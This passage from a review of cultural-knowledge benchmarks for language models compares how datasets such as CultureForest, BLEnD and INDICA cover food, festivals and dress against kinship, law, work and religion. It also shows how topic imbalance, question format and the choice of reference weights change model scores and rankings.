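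Only three of the 17 topics are visible markers (clothing, food and celebrations), while eight concern family, work, religion or manners. The list is much broader than those of collections that cover mainly cuisine, costume and tourism, but the topics may not have equal numbers of questions. An even split of the 1,696 questions would give each topic about 100, or 5.9%. Language had close to an even share in an earlier version, with 6.2% of 1,227 questions, but this doesn't establish the balance between food and family.

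*CultureForest* (2026) lists six topics in BLEnD: food, sports, family, education, holidays and work-life. Two of these, food and holidays, are visible markers. *CulturalBench* counts only five topics, and reports that BLEnD has 500 questions and that both people and a model contributed to it. *CultureForest* counts about 52,600 items for 16 countries and regions. The two totals probably differ because BLEnD uses the same questions for many countries. If the 500 questions were split evenly among six topics, about 83 would concern family and another 83 would concern work.

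OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the 5,378 questions in *CultureForest* from customs described on Cultural Atlas, a reference site about behaviour in different countries. Because the makers of *CultureForest* also published the number of questions on every topic, it is the best case for testing whether model-written items concentrate on food, festivals and dress.

| Topic | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Etiquette | 1,262 | 23.5% |
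| Dates of significance | 1,223 | 22.7% |
| Business culture | 959 | 17.8% |
| Communication | 685 | 12.7% |
| Greetings | 640 | 11.9% |
| Naming | 412 | 7.7% |
| Religion | 131 | 2.4% |
| Family | 66 | 1.2% |

Etiquette has the most items, and there is no separate topic for food or dress, although some etiquette questions may be set at meals. The criticism is wrong about this set's coverage of manners. It is more accurate about festivals, which would mostly fall under dates of significance, and about religion and family, which have the fewest items.

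These topics came from the reference site, not from GPT-4.1, and the researchers then selected which customs to use. Each question had to combine three different customs on the same subject, including at least one that three language models all rated as never acceptable to break. Family life may have fewer such strict rules than greetings do, but the published counts don't show how many family items the selection removed.

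The labels also leave out some of the content. In one question, a young Afghan man who has been studying abroad sees his female cousin at an engagement party in Kabul and must decide how to greet her. The correct answer is to place his right hand on his chest and speak to her without touching her. Choosing it requires knowing how male and female relatives behave in company. One of the three customs behind the question also refers to Islamic principles about the use of the left hand. The set files the question under communication, so it doesn't count toward the totals for family, religion or etiquette.

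### Coverage of each less visible domain

The next table lists the sets with relevant topics and separates model-written sets from those that people wrote alone or with a model's help. It includes IndoCulture, SANSKRITI and the Cultural Commonsense Knowledge Graph (CCKG), all described earlier, as well as MANGO, whose figures come only from its 16 most common concepts.

| Domain | Written by people, or by people with a model | Model-written |
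|---|---|---|
| Etiquette | CulturalBench: greeting, dining, gifts, visiting | CultureForest: 1,902 items on etiquette and greetings; MANGO: 687 assertions |
| Kinship | CulturalBench: family, dating and marriage; BLEnD: family; IndoCulture: family relationships | CultureForest: 66 items; CCKG: 10 of 65 subtopics; MANGO: 1,091 assertions |
| Work | CulturalBench: workplace; BLEnD: work-life | CultureForest: 959 items on business culture; MANGO: 132 assertions on fishing |
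| Religion in practice | CulturalBench: religion; SANSKRITI: religion; IndoCulture: socio-religious life | CultureForest: 131 items; CCKG: socio-religious life |
| Law | CulturalBench: part of politics | CCKG: one subtopic on inheritance |

These are only a few of several hundred sets, so an empty or thin row doesn't prove that nobody has built a test on the subject. The item counts also measure different things. A CultureForest item is a scenario with a question, while a MANGO assertion may be a single sentence.

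#### Etiquette

Existing test sets do cover etiquette. More than a third of CultureForest concerns etiquette or greetings, and four of the 17 topics in CulturalBench are about manners. NormAd is devoted to etiquette, as is TyDiP, a 2022 test by Srinivasan and Choi with 4,500 items on politeness in nine languages.

Coverage is less even across places. The gaps the audit found in context and communicative goals suggest that some regions have few or no tests of how manners change with the situation. Some items may also be shallow, since it is easier to write questions from a list of approved greetings than from a family's dispute about whether a guest was rude.

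#### Kinship

Coverage of kinship is mixed. CulturalBench and BLEnD both include family as a topic, and MANGO is evidence that a model can write a great deal about families.

*CultureForest*, however, has only 66 family items for 53 countries and regions, an average of 1.2 each. Even if the true number is several times higher because of questions like the one about the Afghan cousin, it would be difficult to learn much about any one country from so few. NativQA has about 64,000 items across 18 topics, including clothing, food, plants and weather, but family is not one of them.

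Therefore, only some test sets ignore kinship, and a reader has to check their item counts to find out which.

#### Work

Cultural test sets cover work more often than critics of their focus on food, festivals and dress suggest, but the labels on these items can be misleading. *CultureForest* has 959 items on business culture. In one, a foreign businessperson has agreed on a price with a Nepali company, and the senior manager has confirmed the deal. The businessperson then asks for a further reduction, and the model has to recognise that this is inappropriate.

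The question tests something useful, but from a visitor's perspective. A Nepali employee might care more about how to ask for leave during a family funeral or whether to correct a supervisor in front of others. The published counts don't show how many of the 959 items concern employees rather than visiting executives. The workplace topic in CulturalBench and the work-life topic in BLEnD seem more likely to cover ordinary jobs.

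The criticism that existing test sets omit topics is hard to support for work. They may still treat work superficially, because advice for business travellers is a kind of outsider's knowledge.

#### Religion in practice

Many test sets mention religion, but often as a group identity. Adilazuarda and colleagues list eight papers that use religion to define the people they study. They note that work on religion, race and gender usually examines how models stereotype a group and seldom looks at the group's own culture. A test might check whether a model associates Muslims with violence, but not whether it can describe how a Muslim nurse arranges prayers around a night shift.

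Religion is a separate topic in *CulturalBench*, NativQA and SANSKRITI, though SANSKRITI has fewer questions on religion than on festivals. The gap is wider in *CultureForest*, which has 1,223 items on dates of significance and 131 on religion. Some of the items on dates may cover religious practices such as fasting or prayer, and some of the dates are probably not religious. Even so, both a human-written set and a model-written one have more items on festivals than on religion.

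Existing test sets include religion as a category, but those that allow a comparison cover festivals and holidays much more than religion. This supports fairly well the criticism that cultural test items concentrate on festivals.

#### Law

Law has the weakest coverage in this group. None of the sets in the table has a separate topic for it, whether people or models wrote the questions. *CulturalBench* includes it under politics, and the CCKG covers it only through inheritance. INDICA excludes institutional facts by design.

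Questions under other headings sometimes require legal knowledge. One *CultureForest* question concerns someone who leaves their mother's maiden name off a Philippine passport application because they were born abroad. The answer depends on an official requirement, so a correct answer doesn't necessarily show knowledge of Filipino naming customs.

Legal questions are more likely to appear in tests based on school and professional exams, such as CMMLU for Chinese and KMMLU for Korean. The audit classifies both under knowledge, so researchers who want to know whether models understand law as people encounter it may have to search them question by question. Exam questions on statutes would still leave out informal hearings and family settlements.

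## How topic imbalance changes a cultural competence score

Many cultural test sets have few items on religion, family or law. This imbalance affects a model's average score only if the model is better at some topics than at others, so it doesn't necessarily make the score misleading.

### Measuring the imbalance

Dividing a topic's share of the items by its share in the reference distribution gives a ratio. A ratio of 2 means the topic has twice as many items as it would under the reference distribution, and a ratio of 0 means it has none.

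The effective number of topics describes the whole set in one figure:

effective number of topics = exp(−Σ share × ln(share))

The expression in the outer brackets is the entropy of the shares, which measures how even they are. The full formula gives 7 when seven topics have equal shares and 1 when all the items are on one topic.

Suppose one topic has 50% of the items, another 20%, another 10%, and four more have 5% each. The three largest topics add 0.347, 0.322 and 0.230 to the entropy, and the other four add 0.150 each, so the entropy totals about 1.50. Since exp(1.50) is about 4.5, this set of seven topics is roughly as varied as one that divides its items evenly among four or five.

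The number of effective topics would be the same whether half the items concerned food or law, so it should be reported with the ratios. It also doesn't account for topics that a set leaves out. By this formula, *CultureForest* has 6.3 effective topics out of 8, which suggests good balance even though the set has 66 items on family and no heading for law.

### From topic shares to a score

Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracies on each topic, weighted by topic share:

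score = Σ topic share × accuracy on that topic

Putting the reference shares in place of the topic shares gives the score the model would have received from a set with the reference mix. The difference between the two is the error due to imbalance:

error = Σ (topic share − reference share) × accuracy on that topic

Both sets of shares add up to 100%, so the differences in brackets add up to zero. If accuracy is the same on every topic, the positive and negative terms cancel, leaving no error. Otherwise, extra items raise the score if they are on easy topics and lower it if they are on hard ones.

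The error also can't exceed the share of items that would have to change topic to match the reference, multiplied by the gap between the model's scores on its best and worst topics. If 20% of the items would have to change topic and the gap is 10 points, the score is off by at most 2 points.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *BLEnD-Vis*, published enough detail to try this on real data. They tested 12 models on 21,782 multiple-choice questions adapted from BLEnD, the test of everyday knowledge. A text question might ask what people in a region eat on some occasion, while the image version shows the dish and asks which region it belongs to. These are the average results:

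| Topic | Topic share | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 30.7% | 52.9% | 67.1% |
| Sport | 21.3% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Holidays, celebrations and leisure | 19.7% | 56.2% | 71.4% |
| Family | 10.6% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Work life | 9.5% | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| Education | 8.1% | 45.9% | 70.7% |

Food has almost twice the share it would have if the six topics were equal, but the average text score is 54.0% with the actual shares and 53.7% with equal ones. The difference could have been as large as 5 points, because about 22% of the items would have to change topic to even out the set and accuracy varies by 23 points across topics. It was only 0.3 points because the models' accuracy on food was close to their average.

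With images, the same imbalance lowers the score by 0.4 points, since food is the hardest topic in that format.

The table also shows why "less visible domains" shouldn't be grouped together. Family and work together average 55% on the text questions, about the same as food and holidays together, but models did 23 points better on work than on family. This set can't show how models handle family life in general, because Tan and colleagues kept only the 313 of BLEnD's 500 question templates whose answers a picture could show. They acknowledge that values, norms and social rituals are missing.

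### When the shares change the ranking

An imbalance that hardly moves the average can still affect a comparison between two models. Suppose that model A scores 90% on visible markers and 60% on everything else, while model B scores 80% and 70%. If visible markers make up 60% of the items, A leads:

- A: 0.60 × 90 + 0.40 × 60 = 78
- B: 0.60 × 80 + 0.40 × 70 = 76

If food, festivals and dress make up 15% of the items, B leads by 71.5 to 64.5, though neither model has changed. The two are level when these topics make up half the items, so anyone who prefers A because of its total score is assuming that they deserve more than half the weight. A model that did better than its rival on every topic would lead whatever the shares.

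Real models can have scores this close. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 open questions that native speakers wrote in 11 languages from local sources. Its main score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those the model attempted. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 50.9 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 50.8.

GPT-5.4 did better on language, cultural products and social norms, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better on history and beliefs. History makes up about a quarter of the questions. If it made up half, and the other four categories split the rest equally, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would lead by about 50.8 to 49.2. Neither lead would mean much, because scores on this test have a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

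### Topics with no items

Reweighting can correct an excess of food questions, but it can't supply a missing accuracy. When a topic has no items, the data only put limits on the true score:

- lowest possible score = covered share × accuracy on covered topics
- highest possible score = lowest possible score + missing share

Suppose a model gets 90% on a probe set whose topics make up 60% of the reference distribution. Those topics contribute 54 points to its overall score. The model might get none or all of the missing 40% right, so its score on the full distribution could be anywhere from 54 to 94. Adding more questions on the covered topics would make the 90% more precise but would not narrow the 40-point range.

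BLEnD has no topic for law or religion, although its holiday questions may touch on religion. GPT-4o scored 69.6% on the text questions in *BLEnD-Vis*. If law and religion should together make up a fifth of the score, its true score could be anywhere from about 56%, if it got all of those questions wrong, to about 76%, if it got them all right.

In this case, the ranking is more robust to topic imbalance than the score. GPT-4o beat the next model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, by 7.7 points, and Qwen would have to do about 31 points better on law and religion to draw level. That is possible, but expecting it would require a reason.

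Having very few items on a topic is only slightly better than having none. If a model's accuracy on *CultureForest*'s 66 family items is 70%, the margin of error is about 11 points, compared with 2.5 points for the same accuracy on its 1,262 etiquette items. Giving all eight topics equal weight would make each family item count ten times as much, so chance variation in those answers would also have ten times the effect on the overall score.

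### Whether food is an easy topic

Critics of food questions often assume that these questions inflate models' scores, and *SEA-NLI* (2026) supports that assumption. The test covers Southeast Asian cultures and requires a model to judge whether one statement follows from another. *SEA-NLI* reports average scores of about 72 to 78 out of 100 for cuisine, landmarks and musical instruments, but only 58 to 62 for languages and for science and technology. Adding cuisine questions would therefore raise a model's total on this test.

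Elsewhere they would lower it. Food was below average in *BLEnD-Vis*, and culinary questions were among the hardest in the Indonesian and Sundanese comparison by Putri and colleagues. In *MSQA*, the category closest to visible markers is cultural products and symbols, and it has the lowest average of the five:

| Category in *MSQA* | Average score of 21 models |
|---|---|
| Beliefs, values and knowledge systems | 47.0 |
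| Language and communication | 45.2 |
| Social norms and customs | 42.9 |
| History and collective memory | 41.8 |
| Cultural products and symbols | 41.2 |

The differences are small, and the way Chen and colleagues chose questions may have reduced them. They tried each question on three models and returned it for review if the models often answered it correctly. If cultural products had more easy questions to begin with, this check would have removed more of them.

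Models often score poorly on popular culture, even though it is familiar to nearly everyone who lives in a country. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models on French trivia and found that 18 stayed below 50% on music, films, people and news. Ministral-8B, a small model, scored 27 points lower on music than on history. Larger models generally scored higher, but the gap remained.

There is less evidence on law. In a Thai test with four domains, *WangchanThaiInstruct* (2025) reports that no model exceeded 73% on legal questions, while Google's Gemini passed 88% in the other domains and did best on medicine. The researchers suggest that training data contains little legal text and that laws differ too much between countries for knowledge of one country's law to help with another's. One Thai test can't establish that models also do worse on law in other languages, but if they do,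 leaving out law makes scores too high.

A topic that is easy in one language can be hard in another. *CultureSynth* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini was strong on the humanities and entertainment in Indo-European languages but weak on Arabic literature. Differences between languages can also be larger than differences between topics. In *MSQA*, Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 45.6 and 51.0 in all five categories, but its scores by language ranged from 11.3 in Chinese to 68.9 in French. The formulas apply equally to languages and countries. For this model, a poor balance of languages would distort the total far more than a poor balance of topics.

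Counting mistakes is no substitute for measuring accuracy by topic, because a test set with few questions about law will produce few mistakes about law however badly the models do on them. So although only 2.6% of the wrong answers in *MSQA* involved a legal or institutional reference, the models may still do badly on questions that involve one.

### Choosing a word for an uncle and writing it

Accuracy on a topic also depends on the form of the questions, and kinship is the clearest example. English uses "uncle" for both the elder and younger brothers of a father, while Hindi uses *tau* for the elder and *chacha* for the younger. *Recognized but Not Produced* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) tested whether models could use such words in Hindi, Tamil and Korean.

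Five models wrote birthday greetings and wedding invitations to 25 kinds of relative. In the main test, the prompt spelled out the relationship, such as "father's elder brother". Each model made six attempts for every combination of relative, language and speaker. A program counted an attempt as correct if the message contained an accepted word in the right script. Two of the models also took a version in which they picked the word from four options.

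GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, chose the right word in 91% of multiple-choice cases but wrote it in only 36% of its attempts. Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly in 78% of cases and wrote the word in 24%. GLM-5.1 had the highest writing score of the five models, at 72%, but it did not take the multiple-choice version.

These gaps don't prove that the models knew the words and failed to use them. The multiple-choice questions included the answer, and the researchers did not try to make the wrong options similar to the right one, so a model could get many right by elimination. For example, in the Tamil question about a father's younger brother, all three wrong options were words for women. Pardasani and Singh therefore describe the result as a difference between formats.

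Part of Llama's gap arises simply because it wrote no Korean script in any of its 162 Korean messages. With Korean excluded, it chose correctly in 66% of cases and produced the word in 37%, so the gap falls from 54 points to 29. But GPT-OSS-120B always wrote in the right script, and its gap was at least 42 points in each language.

If kinship makes up 10% of the items in a probe set, switching those items from choosing an answer to writing one would lower GPT-OSS-120B's total score by about 5.5 points, with no change in the topic shares. That drop is bigger than the largest error that the uneven topic shares in *BLEnD-Vis* could have caused.

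Kinship scores also depend on which relatives the item writers choose. The five models averaged 58% correct messages for an elder brother's wife and 4% for a husband's sister's husband. A set with an ideal share of kinship items could therefore still make models look good or bad at kinship.

Format has a large effect on food questions too. In *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 got 96.2% on multiple-choice questions about culinary culture but 72.5% on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture matched a dish. Random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right. If the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, 72.5% corresponds to knowing 45% of the answers, and 96.2% to knowing at least 92%. Real models' guesses aren't purely random, and *CulturalMenuBench* says that this comparison alone can't show whether the lower score comes from a harder format or from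 a failure to apply knowledge.

Anyone comparing scores across topics should check that the questions share a format. If a set's food questions are multiple-choice and its inheritance questions are open-ended, a large gap between the two scores may be mostly due to the difference in format.

### What a score on food leaves out

A model could also know the national dish of every country without understanding how cuisines are related. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a paper presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a test for this kind of understanding. It covers eight models, 170 countries and nine domains, including food, religion, language, holidays and currency.

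MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026) explains a method for mapping which countries a model treats as similar. For each domain, the researchers ask the model the same question about every country, record how much probability it gives to each possible answer, and then compare the countries.

Two numbers summarise the map. Effective rank estimates how many distinct patterns it contains. Researchers usually calculate it as the exponential of an entropy, just like the effective number of topics. The spectral gap ratio is high when countries resemble one another and low when each goes its own way. Together they sort the domains into four types:

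| Example | Distinct patterns | Similarity between countries |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Few | High |
| Currency | Many | Low |
| Food | Many | High, with clusters of related cuisines |
| Religion | Few | Low, with countries in separate blocks |

All eight models put food in the same type as currency, as if each country's cooking were entirely separate from every other's. The researchers conclude that the models had learned national dishes as a list of labels. A probe set that only asked for the dishes would not reveal this, however many it included.

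There is less human evidence for the result. Eighty people, five from each of 16 regions, ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. They placed convenience foods among the domains they expected to vary least, and national dishes among those they expected to vary most, close to currency. So people and models don't seem to differ much on national dishes. The ranking also measures only expected variation, not whether people think cuisines form clusters.

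The analysis draws on Cultural Consensus Theory, a method from anthropology for questions that have no answer key. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) explains that the method estimates a group's shared answers from a survey, rates each person by how closely they agree with the group, and gives more weight to those who agree most. Anthropologists call that rating "cultural competence". This rating differs from a score on a probe set, and a person with an unusual but well-informed view would get a low rating.

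A further experiment tested whether the measure predicted anything useful. GPT-4o simulated users with the breakfast habits of ten real volunteers, and six models recommended recipes to these simulated users in 1,200 conversations. The Llama models, which had done well on cultural structure, asked better questions and gave more suitable recipes than the Gemma models, which had done well on older tests of facts. Seven of the volunteers rated a sample, and their ranking of the models broadly matched the automated judge's, although they found the recipes repetitive.

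The study tested six models from a few families, which is a small sample for a claim about prediction, since the Llama models may be better at both tasks for some unrelated reason. The task was also about food, so we can't conclude from it that the measure would predict good advice on a funeral or a will. The study did not include the large commercial models. Larger models did not always do better in the study, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama outperformed the 70-billion-parameter version.

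Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, had already argued for tests that go beyond facts. In their view, a high score shows only that a model knows the cultures in the test. No test can include every culture, because any combination of region, religion, age or occupation can have its own customs. They want to test whether a model can notice that a culture is unfamiliar, keep the conversation going, and learn quickly. Changing the topic weights would not make ordinary accuracy a measure of those abilities.

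*Repertoires, Not Scores* questions whether accuracy is the right measure. It draws on sociologists who regard cultural competence as the ability to act differently in different situations, so a model that changes its answer with the setting may be right to do so. The proposed measure, persistence, divides how much a model's preferences shift between meaningfully different situations by how much they shift when only incidental details, such as the wording, change. This objection to accuracy matters most for etiquette. If the right way to refuse food depends on who is offering, a question that doesn't specify the host has no single correct answer, and the accuracy in the score formula means very little.

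### Choosing a reference distribution

Every error calculation depends on the reference shares, which researchers can reasonably set in at least four ways. Each way measures something different about the model, so the choice can reverse the ranking of models A and B from the earlier example.

Weighting topics equally measures how well a model does on an average topic. With eight headings (food, festivals, dress, kinship, law, work, religion and etiquette), visible markers get 37.5% of the weight and B leads A by about 74 to 71. Equal weighting is less neutral than it looks, because the result depends on how the topics are divided. Splitting food into dishes, drinks and sweets would give visible markers five of ten headings, and A and B would tie at 75.

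A score weighted by residents' priorities measures how well a model knows what people consider central to their own culture. Van Liemt and colleagues have collected such priorities in nine countries, but the answers leaned heavily towards buildings and would probably change with the wording of the question. These priorities can also differ from what people need to ask about. Someone who is proud of a temple may have no questions about it but need advice on an inheritance, which they may not think of as culture.

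A company that wants to know how often its users will get a correct answer should weight topics by how often people ask about them. Chat logs can provide these weights, but a few people can dominate the logs. *WaLLM* (2025) describes 96 people who used a chatbot on WhatsApp. Cultural and general knowledge made up 17% of the queries, but eight regular users sent 83% of the freely typed questions. Weights taken from these logs would mostly reflect those eight people's interests. Giving each user the same total weight would help, although someone who asked one question would then count as much as someone who asked hundreds.

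Larger logs have similar problems. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) removed programming questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, because a niche group of users had sent so many. WildChat's contributors agreed to share their conversations in return for free access, so they may not resemble other users. It is also hard to tell which culture a question comes from. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) treats the location of a user's internet address as only a rough guide, and someone writing from London may be asking about a wedding in Lagos.

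Logs also record only what people chose to ask. If a chatbot gives poor answers about family law, people may stop asking about it, and the topic's weight will fall because the model is bad at it.

Weighting topics by how often people ask about them treats all mistakes as equally harmful. One way to account for likely harm is to multiply each topic's frequency by the harm a typical mistake does. Suppose that 90 of every 100 questions concern visible markers and 10 concern inheritance and other less visible matters, and that a mistake on the second kind does 50 times as much harm. By frequency alone, visible markers have 90% of the weight and A leads by 87 to 79. When harm is included, their share falls to 90 ÷ (90 + 500), or about 15%, and B leads by about 71.5 to 64.5.

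The multiplier of 50 is invented, and a real one would be hard to defend. Topic is also an imperfect guide to how much harm an error does. Chen and colleagues describe a shopping assistant in Japan that recommends a condolence envelope tied with a knot meant for occasions that people expect to recur. A taxonomy might file the question under gifts or symbols, but a customer who took the advice would give a bereaved family an envelope that implies a wish for another death. A mistaken belief about koshari usually does no harm, unless the person asking is allergic to one of the ingredients. Weights based on harm would therefore work better for individual items than for whole topics, but someone who knows the culture would have to judge each item.

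## Ways to widen coverage and their limits

Reweighting existing questions cannot cover subjects that have no questions. Test builders have tried to fill these gaps by working through a taxonomy, letting residents steer the model, combining several sources, and starting from written descriptions of social norms. These methods add subjects, but people's choices along the way can bring back the concentration on food, festivals and dress.

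### Working through a taxonomy

A team that starts from a taxonomy picks headings, has a model suggest narrower topics under each, and then has it write questions on those topics. Madhusudan and colleagues did this for INDICA with the Outline of Cultural Materials, the index anthropologists use for ethnographies. They kept eight domains: interpersonal relations, education, clothing and adornment, food, communication, finance, festivals and rituals, and traffic and transport. Within these, they used 18 subcategories, including gift giving, etiquette, ornament, food preparation and credit.

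A broad taxonomy doesn't widen coverage if the team skips the relevant headings. The Outline has headings for marriage, family and law, but the researchers list all three among the categories they left out, because they wanted to avoid personal experience and institutional facts. None of the eight domains covers work either.

For each subcategory, GPT-4 read the Outline's definition and proposed about eight to ten topics, and the researchers chose which to keep. After GPT-4 had extended the researchers' sample questions, a last filter removed any question on which no region reached agreement. The published lists make it possible to follow dress, food, and festivals and rituals through these steps:

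| Step in building INDICA | Total | On dress, food, or festivals and rituals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Subcategories | 18 | 7 | 39% |
| Topics kept | 39 | 17 | 44% |
| Sample questions | 206 | 94 | 46% |
| Final questions | 515 | 218 | 42% |

The concentration on food, festivals and dress rose most when the researchers chose topics, keeping two from most subcategories but four from "rest days and holidays". The final share is slightly below the share among the sample questions, so GPT-4 doesn't seem to have added to the concentration that people's choices had already produced.

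There are 16 sample questions on special garments, 14 on food preparation and nine on ornaments. Food also appears under other headings. Of the six sample questions on receiving visitors, one is about the drink a host offers, another is about the dishes people make for relatives, and a third is about the utensils they use.

The 42% probably overstates the share of visible markers, because "festivals and rituals" includes much religion in practice. Five of its nine topics come from the Outline's subcategories for ritual and organised ceremonial, with sample questions on who may go on a pilgrimage and how people show reverence to a sacred text. If the nine topics have equal numbers of questions, counting those five as religion lowers the share of visible markers to about 31% and gives religion in practice about 12%.

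The choice of topics affected depth as well as balance. Under diet, GPT-4 proposed food taboos and how diet varies with gender, age and social class, but the researchers kept staple foods and seasonal changes. Under etiquette, they kept greetings and table manners but dropped deference to superiors and the social penalties for rudeness. They required every topic to support at least 15 distinct questions, which may explain some of these decisions, since it is easy to write 15 questions about staple foods. The deeper proposals came partly from GPT-4's instructions, which asked for topics on which a mistake could cause shame or offence, and probably partly from the Outline's definitions.

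*CultureSynth* used a very different taxonomy and got a very different balance of topics. It merged five library classifications into 12 main topics: social sciences, philosophy and psychology, religion, political science, law, education, language, literature, medicine, applied sciences, arts, and recreation. GPT-4 expanded these into narrower topics and keywords for each country or language. The pipeline then looked up the keywords in sources such as Wikipedia. Models extracted facts from the pages and wrote a question and answer from each one.

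The full collection of 19,360 question-and-answer pairs in seven languages is uneven because some topics had many more keywords than others. Its Arabic questions lean towards social sciences and its Chinese ones towards the arts and applied sciences. The researchers therefore released a balanced set of 4,149 pairs. They report 50 to 54 pairs for each topic in each language, but that would total at least 4,200, so some groups must be smaller. The published law scores are consistent with 343 pairs, ranging from 33 in Portuguese to 54 in French and Spanish. That is about 8% of the set, a substantial share for a subject that most cultural test sets barely cover.

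The same taxonomy almost eliminates questions about food and dress. Each is one of 21 subheadings under social sciences, alongside demography and statistics. If every subheading had the same number of questions, the released set would contain about 34 on food and dress together, or about five per language. Etiquette would also get few questions, and neither family nor working life has its own subheading. Libraries need as much shelf space for medicine as for many social customs combined, but a cultural test need not copy those proportions.

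Two native speakers per language checked a sample of 120 question-answer pairs. On average, they judged 95.8% of the questions clear, 98.8% of the answers good and 83.9% of the questions culturally relevant. A question counted as relevant if its answer would differ between cultures or if it mentioned something specific to one culture. Even by this easy standard, only 71.4% of the Arabic questions and 67.3% of the Korean questions counted as relevant.

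Another weakness particularly affects questions about law. The prompt barred the model from naming any country in its questions, so the language has to indicate which country a question is about. This can work in Japanese, but a question in Spanish about how long a tenant may stay after a lease ends could have one answer in Mexico and another in Spain. A model that gives the correct Mexican rule might lose to one that happens to give the rule for the country in the reference answer.

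### Letting residents redirect the model

Teams that work from a taxonomy usually settle the subjects before any resident sees a question. *Culture Cartography* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2025) lets residents change the subjects. Its tool starts with a topic such as gifts, and GPT-3.5 suggests up to five questions about it. The resident picks or rewrites a question, and the model offers up to five answers. The tool then asks the model whether each answer is correct and flags any that the model gives a probability of 0.4 or less. Residents can edit, delete or add anything, and the model bases its next questions on their changes.

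Nineteen Indonesians and nine Nigerians, from 20 ethnic and language groups, used the tool. For comparison, they also answered questions about social norms. They saw four of the model's answers to each question and added up to four more that they thought a model wouldn't be able to give, but they couldn't change the question.

The researchers then had seven models list 100 answers to each question and counted how many of the people's answers appeared in the lists. GPT-4o decided whether answers matched, and agreed with a researcher in 85% of the 75 cases they checked. All four models in this table recalled significantly fewer answers when people had been free to change the questions:

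| Model | Indonesia: fixed questions → free | Nigeria: fixed questions → free |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 91% → 85% | 92% → 82% |
| GPT-4o | 75% → 66% | 83% → 70% |
| Llama 4 | 72% → 61% | 79% → 70% |
| o3-mini | 72% → 56% | 74% → 66% |

The method therefore produced harder material, but the study can't show whether it changed the mix of topics, because Ziems and colleagues sorted only the answers that DeepSeek R1 failed to recall. The Nigerian percentages are consistent with a total of 96 such answers, of which 29 concerned family roles and nine funeral rituals. The family count could mean that people gave more answers about family life or only that R1 knew less about it, and the study lacks the same count for the fixed questions, which is needed to tell. The two most common labels, "community engagement" and "cultural preservation", are too broad to show which topics people covered.

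The difference in difficulty may also be partly due to topic, because the fixed questions were all about behavioural norms while the free ones could be about anything.

A question can become more local and still be about a visible marker of culture. In the researchers' main example, a Muslim woman from Java replaces a question about Christmas gifts with one about gifts at Eid. Her version suits her life much better, but it is still about a festival. The researchers may have encouraged such choices in their training video, where they told people that an interesting question should distinguish their culture from others. But they also asked for topics that matter to the community and showed how to add a question about wedding budgets.

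The clearest benefit is access to knowledge that is hard to find online. When Ziems and colleagues gave GPT-4o a web search tool, it recalled no more of the Indonesian answers (62% with search, 66% without) and far fewer of the Nigerian ones (55% with search, 70% without). Search may have changed the kind of list the model wrote, so the drop doesn't prove that the answers were missing from the web. But a pipeline that needs a web page for every item would probably miss many of these answers.

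### Combining several sources

*Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes SCALE, a collection of cultural material from a database, a language model and local contributors. The collection covers 29 countries and contains names of things, such as kimono and lavash, rather than finished questions. Test builders could use these names as seed concepts.

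The team began with items from Wikidata. For each country and category, they then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the items they already had and asked for 30 more. They repeated this ten times, with a growing list of items to avoid. This is a good way to get past a model's most common answers, since it can't keep repeating the same dish. Finally, people in nine countries contributed items, which added about 200 new ones per category.

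The team used all three sources to fill the same list of seven categories: clothing and accessories, cuisine, holidays and festivals, landmarks, historical events, sportspeople, and sports teams. The list includes none of the less visible domains. Local contributors could have filled that gap, but the team asked them only about cuisine, clothing, and holidays and festivals.

The team did this because landmarks and historical events made up about 90% of the collection, and the databases contained much less on food and clothes. Whether a collection has too much food depends on what else its builders thought of including. A collection of names also can't cover family duties well, because they often have no name.

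Stepanyan and colleagues ranked Gemini's suggestions by popularity in web searches and sent only the least popular 30% to three local annotators for checking, reasoning that obscure items were more likely to be invented. But a famous dish that Gemini had assigned to the wrong country would rank high and so would not be checked.

An item stayed in the collection if even one of the three annotators accepted it. This protects regional customs that most people in a country don't know, at the price of letting in more mistakes. Suppose that 30% of annotators would recognise a genuine regional custom, and that 10% would wrongly accept an invented one. Assuming that they judge independently, the two rules compare as follows:

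| Rule | Genuine regional customs kept | Invented customs kept |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three accepts | 66% | 27% |
| At least two of three accept | 22% | 3% |

Neither rule suits every domain. An informal way of settling land disputes might exist in only one district, so finding annotators from that district would make more sense than adjusting the number of votes.

### Starting from social norms

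Builders can also start from descriptions of how people should behave, as *CultureForest* did with the Cultural Atlas. This worked well for etiquette and business but not for family, which received only 66 of the 5,378 items.

Each question combines three customs, so a single fact is rarely enough to answer it. The correct option follows all three, and each wrong option breaks one. In the question about the young Afghan greeting his cousin, he offers his left hand in one wrong option, touches her shoulder in another and winks at her in the third. Knowledge of the custom about winking rules out only the third.

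Leading models still chose the right option more than 90% of the time. They did much worse when they had to judge the four options separately and get all four right. GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 53% and Llama 3.3 70B from 96% to 31%. Norm-based items can therefore be hard, but the multiple-choice version no longer distinguishes between the best models.

Three human reviewers checked whether each option respected or broke the stated customs, and they agreed unanimously in 98% of cases. They were told to rely on the stated custom and not on their own knowledge. The high agreement therefore shows that GPT-4.1 followed the plan, but not that people in Kabul would recognise the customs or still follow them.

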